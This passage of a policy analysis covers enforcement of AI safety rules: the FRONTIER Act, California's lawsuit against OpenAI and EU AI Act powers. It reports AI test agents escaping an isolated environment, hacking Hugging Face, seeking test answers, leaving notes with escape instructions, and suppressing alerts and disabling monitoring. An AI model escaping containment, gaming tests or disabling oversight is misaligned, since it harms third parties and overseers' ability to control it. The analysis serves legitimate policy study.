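Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But it defines a large developer partly by spending, so a well-funded start-up could not avoid these rules as easily as it could in California. A company with only $50 million in revenue over three years would qualify if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development.

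The bill would also require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified. A federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which no state law does.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but it counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A developer that published its framework 90 days late could owe up to $90 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as a single violation. The government would have to sue in court to collect, which should avoid the dispute over juries that followed *Jarkesy*.

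The bill comes closest to a repair deadline in its rules for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each developer would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. If the verifier recommended corrective action, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether this was adequate.

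A developer could owe $1 million a day for not replying, but the bill sets no penalty for failing to carry out the recommendation. A developer could meet the deadline by sending an inadequate plan, even if the verifier then issued a critical opinion. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

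Once a catastrophe is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending work on a model or its use. The order would include a timeline for compliance and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

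This is a stop order with a large daily penalty, and no state's frontier AI law has anything like it. But a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might profit by paying the penalty and continuing to sell access to the model. The bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which would probably worry executives more than the money.

Developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish their first framework. The July version of the bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Unless this restriction was also delayed by a year, there could be a period when no government could enforce a framework.

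On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The full text was still not public at the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Unfinished bills expire when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which should improve the chances of a version that leaves stronger state laws alone.

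Someone would then have to decide which laws are stronger, which could be hard even when comparing only the penalties. Illinois allows a penalty of up to $3 million for a violation that lasts one day, three times the federal maximum, but from the fourth day the federal penalty could be larger.

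## Using general law against AI developers after an incident

When an AI developer causes harm that no AI safety law covers, a state can use the laws that apply to every business. California did so in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. These laws cover almost any kind of harm, but a state usually uses them only after the harm has happened. They also set no deadlines for fixing hazards, so a state can't win just by showing that a company was late to fix one.

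### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, without the filters that stop its released products from attempting dangerous hacking. It ran the models as agents, which can take long series of actions without human direction, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. The agents got out of the environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test.

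Hugging Face's logs show about 17,600 hostile actions between 9 and 13 July, and California alleges that roughly 700 agents took part, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI did not notice the intrusion and learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected it. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

SB 53 did not help because the state concluded that the hack fell below its reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to widen the law to cover models in training or testing (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). It wanted the law to apply to conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That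 change would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the roughly 17,000 edits that California alleges OpenAI's agents made to a website called DseWiki in May and June, since a nuisance on a public site need not expose anything confidential.

### A demand with no order behind it

The first official response came from other states. On 3 August, thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, 15 attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed that it "can conduct such activities in a controlled and responsible way" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

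This reads like a stop order, and it puts the burden of proof on the company, as NHTSA did with Takata's remaining inflators. But OpenAI had no legal duty to obey, and it would have owed no penalty for ignoring the demand and continuing the tests. The attorneys general had no court order and named no law that let them halt the tests themselves. They wrote only that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and privacy laws.

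The attorneys general's demand that OpenAI preserve its records had more force, because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence relevant to a lawsuit. They listed eleven kinds of record, one of which was any notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves, including instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls. Press reports had described such notes, and the attorneys general cited them as a sign that OpenAI had been warned.

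One could also reasonably object to the demand itself. Developers run these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a long halt could leave OpenAI knowing less about its own hazards. A short halt while the company repaired the test environment would have been much easier to defend, and the letter's wording allowed for one.

According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight states, including six of the 15 signatories, sued OpenAI on 14 October. Those suits concern harm to children and adults who use ChatGPT, not the hack. Florida, another signatory, had already brought a similar suit in June.

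### What California has to prove

California's case against OpenAI is the most direct so far. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of them SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tests its models and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

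Neither claim requires California to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack to happen. The federal law against hacking is aimed at people who break into computers intentionally, and OpenAI maintains that no human directed its agents to do this, so a prosecutor using that law would have to explain whose intention counted. California can instead focus on decisions people made, such as where to run the tests and how closely to watch them.

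What OpenAI knew still matters, especially for the nuisance claim. In California's leading modern precedent, a state appeals court held paint companies responsible because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The court required actual knowledge, so proof that the companies should have known would not have been enough.

The state has several kinds of evidence that OpenAI knew:

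- it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade;
- it knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively to complete a task, and it deliberately removed safeguards from the ones it was testing;
- in the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

The last allegation could mean that staff saw the signs and carried on, in which case OpenAI had actual knowledge, or that nobody was looking, which would make OpenAI more like a manufacturer that never reads its own test results. The known incidents from May and June don't settle which it was, because OpenAI and outsiders identified at least some of them only after July. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).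 This suggests that somebody inside the company had recognised the gap.

OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the number sound worse than it may be, because not all of the incidents were cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe, as Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The state says it can't judge, because OpenAI has not given it a detailed account of the incidents. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and says it received mostly blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times.

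OpenAI's main public answer is that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, so the complaint about fairness has some merit. But it could backfire as a legal defence, because a developer will struggle more to argue that an attack was unforeseeable if every developer knows about the hazard. OSHA can similarly use an industry's knowledge of a workplace hazard to prove that it was "recognised".

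OpenAI's stronger argument is that it has already acted. It told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It now runs its frontier training without live internet access. These changes matter because a judge asked to stop a nuisance will want to know whether one still exists. The state's best reply may be OpenAI's own early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

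### When a broken safety promise is deception

A company can break a safety promise without deceiving anyone. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that would affect their choices. Under California's similar ban on fraudulent practices, the attorney general has to show that members of the public were likely to be misled, but not that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

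The clearest cases are false statements about what a developer is currently doing. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. If nobody noticed hundreds of agents attacking another company for days, a court could well find that this assurance was false when OpenAI gave it. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a related allegation that the company never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework.

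Promises about the future are harder to challenge as deceptive. Openly dropping a promise to pause at some danger level, as Anthropic did in February 2026, is not in itself deceptive. The promise would be deceptive if the company had never meant to keep it, or kept advertising it after privately abandoning it. Vague assurances are the hardest to challenge, because a statement that a company "takes safety seriously" contains nothing specific that a court could check against the facts.

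The state also has to connect the statement to somebody's choices. People who pay for ChatGPT might care a lot about how it handles their data and very little about how OpenAI isolates its test models. Hugging Face, which was attacked, was not harmed by believing a promise. Deception law therefore fits this incident somewhat awkwardly. The nuisance claim may be useful because it would apply even to a developer that had promised nothing.

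A deception case can also discourage candour. California built its complaint partly on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, and other developers will have noticed. GM's staff avoided the word "defect" for a similar reason. However, deception depends on a gap between what a company says and what it does, and a company can close that gap by admitting its weaknesses as well as by fixing them. A developer that had written "our monitoring has gaps" would have given the state less evidence of deception, but more evidence of knowledge for the other claim.

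### Why the FTC's first penalty is often zero

The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation since the hack, but Myrow points out that these can take years. It also has a weakness that California doesn't share. Congress gave the commission a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices but generally did not let it fine a company for breaking the ban the first time. The commission can order the company to stop. It can seek civil penalties, now up to $53,088 per violation, mainly when a company

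- breaks an order that already binds it;
- breaks a specific rule, such as the one on children's privacy online;
- does something that the commission has already found illegal in another case, after receiving notice of that finding.

In 2021 the Supreme Court also closed the route that the commission had most often used to recover money for consumers.

Facebook's case shows how much larger the penalty for a second offence can be than for a first. In 2012 it settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It paid nothing, but accepted an order that would last 20 years. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking that order.

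This partly resembles the escalating penalties in Harrington's model, since a company under an order has far more to lose than one that isn't. But the first stage is very lenient and can take years. An AI developer that broke a safety promise in 2026 might receive an order in 2028 and pay its first penalty only for a violation after that. By then it would have replaced the original models several times.

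### Counting violations at $2,500 each

California law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, including for a first offence, and the state is seeking that amount from each defendant. The complaint names two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, and allows for up to 100 more. Florida law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In both states, the total depends mostly on what counts as one violation.

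The law does not define a violation, so judges choose a unit that suits the case. In a 1973 case against a company that sold encyclopaedias door to door, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the company's false claims, however many that person heard. In a later case about pelvic implants, the state counted a violation each time Johnson & Johnson circulated a misleading message to doctors or patients. The trial judge found about 275,000 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum. An appeals court threw out some of the violations in 2022 but left a penalty of $302 million.

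The results for OpenAI vary widely depending on the unit used. The last row uses an invented number of people, because nobody has established how many Californians saw OpenAI's assurances about testing.

| Unit | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each hostile action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
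| Each person who saw a misleading assurance | 1 million | $5 billion |

The first figure is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The third is less than two days' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. Only the last would be a serious financial threat, and a judge would almost certainly not impose all of it. Judges must consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful and how much the defendant can pay, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

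California's precedents favour counting violations by the number of people or messages, so the deception claim probably carries the most financial risk. Counting each of an agent's actions as a violation would be new and would produce odd results. The developer of an agent that gave up after a thousand failed attempts to break into a system would face a larger penalty than the developer of one that got in on the first attempt.

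Under the Unfair Competition Law, a developer can't estimate its expected penalty to within a factor of a thousand. That uncertainty might make a nervous company more careful, but it also makes the lowest figure easy for managers to assume. The state may also accept a low penalty to avoid years of argument.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This resembles EPA's recovery of economic benefit, but the profit from a test is very hard to measure. OpenAI did not sell the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the state would have to show what the company saved by isolating and monitoring them poorly, or how much sooner it released a product as a result.

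### How a court order could set a deadline

The money may be less important than the safety measures California is seeking. The state wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In a nuisance case, this remedy is called abatement. The judge can set deadlines, appoint someone to check the work and require regular reports. The result would be much like a consent order, except that OpenAI would not have agreed to it.

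No US regulator can currently set a deadline for OpenAI to repair a test environment. A judge who ordered it to repair one by 1 June would create an abatement date for a single company. The order would have to be specific, because courts don't punish companies for breaking orders they could not understand. An order to maintain "adequate safeguards" would be too vague. A judge could instead ban hacking tests on any system with a route to the internet and require an outside engineer to certify compliance every month.

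If OpenAI intentionally broke an order under the Unfair Competition Law, it could owe up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A year's delay could cost up to about $2.2 million, compared with $365 million under the federal FRONTIER Act, which allows $1 million a day. The more serious threat is that a judge can hold the company and its officers in contempt, or forbid the tests altogether if the company misses a deadline.

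An appeal could also delay the work. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order to do something, such as building a monitoring system, but not an order to stop doing something. The state would therefore get faster protection by asking the judge to forbid unsafe tests than by asking the judge to require better ones. A judge could issue a preliminary order before the trial, but only if the state showed that it was likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order would.

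The lead paint case shows how long a lawsuit under general law can take. Local governments began it in 2000. In 2014 a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead hazards from homes, and gave the programme four years. An appeals court then limited the order to older houses, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began. Lead paint stays on a wall that long, but an AI model stays in use for only a year or two, so a court that took even three years would be setting rules for systems that OpenAI no longer ran.

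The suit could still be useful before any ruling. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. For a hazard that only the developer can see, that account may be more useful than the penalties. But most cases settle, and if this one settles before trial, the public will learn much less. A settlement could include deadlines and agreed penalties for missing them, as Takata's did, and the state would probably get a settlement sooner than a judgment.

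Private plaintiffs can also sue. A public interest law nonprofit filed its own case over the hack in a California court in September, arguing that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Private plaintiffs can ask a judge for an order, but only public prosecutors can collect the $2,500 penalties.

### Self-driving cars already have a regulator

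Bonta compared OpenAI's models to cars and toys, which nobody may build or test without proper safeguards. The comparison is most useful for self-driving cars, whose developers faced a safety regulator from the start. NHTSA treats a fault in driving software as a vehicle defect and can require a recall. Since 2021 it has also ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, with penalties if they don't.

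NHTSA used that order against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by GM. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. In a September 2024 consent order, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, submit a plan for improving its reports and accept closer oversight for at least two years. Two months later it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000.

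These were small sums for a business on which GM spent more than $10 billion. California's motor vehicle department hurt Cruise far more when it suspended the company's permits to run cars without a driver, 22 days after the crash. Cruise soon stopped operating nationwide, and GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. The department could act that fast because a company needs its permission to test a driverless car on a public road, whereas no permit is needed to test an AI model that can hack. California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company announced the attack, and by the end of November no court had ordered OpenAI to do anything.

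The case of Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, shows what a regulator can do without a penalty. In autumn 2025 its cars repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 violations in a few months and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were running, but Waymo refused. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, all of which had already received new software in November.

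A carmaker can take years to replace millions of airbags, whereas Waymo updated its whole fleet in weeks. But the district reported further violations after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. Waymo could therefore have easily met a deadline for installing new software without protecting the children. For AI systems, a regulator would do better to set a deadline for the company to show that the dangerous behaviour has stopped, and to keep checking afterwards.

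California's motor vehicle department has also used a deadline to stop misleading claims. In 2022 it accused Tesla of using the name "Autopilot" for a system that still needed an attentive driver. A judge agreed in December 2025 and proposed suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. Before any suspension took effect, the department gave Tesla about two months to correct its marketing. Tesla stopped using the name in California, and the department dropped the suspension in February 2026. The case took more than three years to reach a decision, but Tesla complied within weeks once it faced a deadline and the possible suspension of its licences.

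NHTSA's powers would not fit AI developers well. A recall applies to products that people use, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A crash on a city street also has witnesses, whereas OpenAI's agents had been misusing other organisations' systems for weeks before anyone traced them to the company. Of the powers used against Cruise, suspending a testing permit would have been the most useful, because an official could have done so in July without first proving that OpenAI had deceived anyone.

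## Information requests, corrective measures and fines under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to require an AI developer to make a dangerous model safer or take it off the market. It acts through its AI Office under the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers products from chatbots to medical devices. The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois give no official that power.

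The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers, the companies that put these models on the EU market, must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models must also test and secure them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm ("systemic risk") and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological incidents among these risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

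### From a question to a fine

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a series of powers designed to escalate.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | 91 | Demand documents and other information by a set date |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a systemic risk |
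| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit the model's availability or take it off the market |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If a company's answers to an information request are not enough, the European Commission can demand access to the model by a fixed date. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to ask for the model's weights, its source code and any access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record the tests. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

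A request for corrective measures is the closest thing in the Act to a workplace abatement order. The Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern. It can set a deadline, and the company can request an extension before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether the company has good reasons and whether a delay would harm the investigation. An employer that asks OSHA for more time must also explain how it is protecting workers in the meantime, but the Commission's rules on extensions have no similar requirement.

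The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a provider has broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. A company might challenge such an order in court, however, because the power comes from the Commission's procedural rules and Article 93 does not mention it.

For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is

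0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover, for which 3% would be a smaller sum.

If this company would lose €10 million by delaying a release to finish a safeguard, the delay would be worthwhile once the company saw more than a 1.7% chance of paying a €600 million fine. But the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a company would probably expect much less than the maximum for one late safeguard. If it expected a €50 million fine, the chance would have to be above 20%.

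The same maximum applies to a company that ignores an information request or gives a misleading answer, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Christoph gives a lower figure of 1% of turnover, but Article 101 has only one maximum. A single maximum is better for enforcement because, if the limit for refusing to answer were 1%, a company with €20 billion in turnover and a serious breach to hide could cut its maximum fine from €600 million to €200 million by staying silent.

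Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose the fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts this period, normally up to ten years in total. A company can appeal to the EU's courts, but an appeal does not automatically suspend the fine or an order to act. Contesting an OSHA citation, by contrast, does suspend the duty to fix a hazard.

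### What the code of practice adds

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, supplies many of the missing details. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

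Signatories with the most advanced models must write a safety framework and follow it. They set their own danger levels, as developers do in California, but must also justify those levels to the AI Office and send it a report on each model's risks. Following a weak framework is enough in California but could violate Article 55 in the EU, because the Act requires developers to reduce the risk.

The code also sets time limits for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

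| Incident | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, because an attack can spread to other victims within hours, while it can take time to establish that a model contributed to a death. The deadline for cybersecurity breaches also applies to attacks that injure nobody. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack, but under the code a company would probably have to report a breach that serious within five days.

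After the first report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code does not set a deadline for fixing the problem.

### Breaking the code and breaking the Act

The Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking the code. It has to show that the company broke the Act, failed to answer a request, refused access to a model or ignored a measure under Article 93. But signatories can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and a company that stops following the code has to demonstrate this in some other way.

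For example, a signatory might report a serious cyberattack after eight days, missing the code's five-day limit. To fine the company, the Commission would have to argue that eight days was an "undue delay" under Article 55. The company would find that hard to dispute after agreeing that five days was enough. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

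The Commission has also promised to place more trust in signatories, while other providers can expect more requests for information, Christoph reports. Signatories resemble the trusted group in Harrington's model of enforcement, except that a company joins by making a promise instead of passing an inspection. The arrangement will work only if the AI Office checks whether signatories keep their promises and treats them differently when they don't.

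Under Article 93, the Commission can also close a case by making a company's commitments to deal with a systemic risk legally binding. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. This is similar to a consent order, but Article 93 does not provide for agreed penalties like Takata's.

### The first requests

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice", but it used its formal powers within about three weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already been sent requests.

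Some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. Others, about copyright, went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. The AI Office tried persuasion first and then used its legal powers on the companies that had not responded, which is how Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator should escalate.

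OpenAI and Anthropic received further questions about their models' attacks on other organisations. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report recounted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

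The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

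California complained that OpenAI had barely answered its subpoena. If OpenAI gave the Commission an incomplete answer, that alone could lead to a fine.

However, the Commission may struggle to use its powers fully. Soares reports that its AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. It also has to consider how the US government will respond. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. A company that expects political pressure to protect it will think a large fine much less likely than the law alone would suggest.

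### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out the attacks during tests, and some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to tests. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" and exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for these purposes before release.

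Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports one answer to this objection from a Commission official. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This argument is weak. A company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and nobody supplied Hugging Face with the agents that broke into its systems. The official's reading would also start the duty only after a model had escaped, too late to require the developer to contain it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that limit does not obviously help the Commission either, since OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated.

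Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean very little if the article covered nothing a company did before release. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a provider does to a model, from the start of its main training run, as part of the same model's life. If a company was testing a version of a model it already sold in the EU, the Commission could argue that Article 55 applied to the test.

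The argument is harder to make for a model that the company never releases. A developer may withhold a model because it is too dangerous. If the argument fails for such models, the Act would protect the public least from the models that developers consider most dangerous, at least during testing.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to a headline in Euractiv. This doesn't settle whether the Act required it to, because a cautious company may report an incident even if it doubts that it has to. The EU's courts may eventually decide, but companies could dispute the point for years. Legislators could settle it sooner by amending the exemption so that it doesn't cover tests of dangerous abilities in the most advanced models.

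### Daily penalties and the decision on X

The Commission cannot impose a daily penalty on a provider for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Article 101 provides only for a fine, which can be larger if the breach lasts longer. The Commission's procedural rules mention "periodic penalty payments" in setting time limits for collecting money, but they cannot create a penalty that the Act does not contain.

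The position is different for AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's models. Since July 2026, the AI Office has been able to order a company to bring certain systems into line with the Act within a reasonable period. Under *Article 75c*, if the company does not comply, it can owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The article applies mainly to systems from the company that made the underlying model and to systems within very large online platforms and search engines. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is

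0.05 × €20 billion ÷ 365 = about €2.7 million a day.

After 90 days the company could owe nearly €250 million, in addition to any fine for the original breach. OSHA normally limits daily penalties to 30 days, but *Article 75c* sets no such limit. The article combines an order to fix a problem, a deadline and a daily penalty, so it is the closest equivalent in the EU's AI rules to how OSHA handles an unrepaired machine. But an experimental model that escapes from a test is usually not part of a product on sale, so the daily penalty would not help with an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

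The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. In December 2025, in its first decision that a platform had broken this law, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million. It found that X had misled people by selling the blue check marks that used to show that an account was genuine, had kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

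The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would deal with the check marks and 90 working days to submit a plan for the other two problems. X could owe daily penalties if it did not comply with the decision. The Commission could set similar deadlines for the provider of a general-purpose model, but if the provider missed them, the Commission would have to start proceedings for another fine or restrict the model.

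The case against X also took two years, even though anyone could see the check marks on the website. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and took as long, it would not reach a decision until early 2029. The Commission could protect people sooner by ordering interim measures or restricting a model than by imposing a fine.

### The high-risk deadline

The EU postponed one of the AI Act's main deadlines just before it arrived. The Act sets detailed safety requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. They were to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. Legislators also gave makers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, an extra year, until 2 August 2028.

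The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. It cites delays in setting up the national bodies that check compliance and in producing the technical standards that tell companies how to meet the requirements. These are good reasons for an extension, because it would be unfair to fine companies for failing to meet requirements before those standards were finished.

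Because of the postponement, job applicants and borrowers will wait 16 months longer for the protection. Companies that prepared on time spent money that their competitors could put off spending, which gives companies a reason to wait before the next deadline. When Congress extended the deadline for automatic train control, US railways also learned that they could benefit from waiting, although in that case much of the unfinished work was their own.

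The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, would have made the new date depend partly on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. The final law has fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for these more easily, and they can't gain time by slowing work on the standards, which many of their own experts help write. But the original date was fixed too, and the standards were still late. If they are late again, the EU will have to choose in 2027 between another extension and enforcing rules that companies find hard to interpret.

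Legislators postponed some parts of the Act but added a ban on certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026. They also left the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models in place, as the law firm WSGR points out. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Many of those models will have gone out of use by then, so the hazards they pose may end before their providers have to comply.
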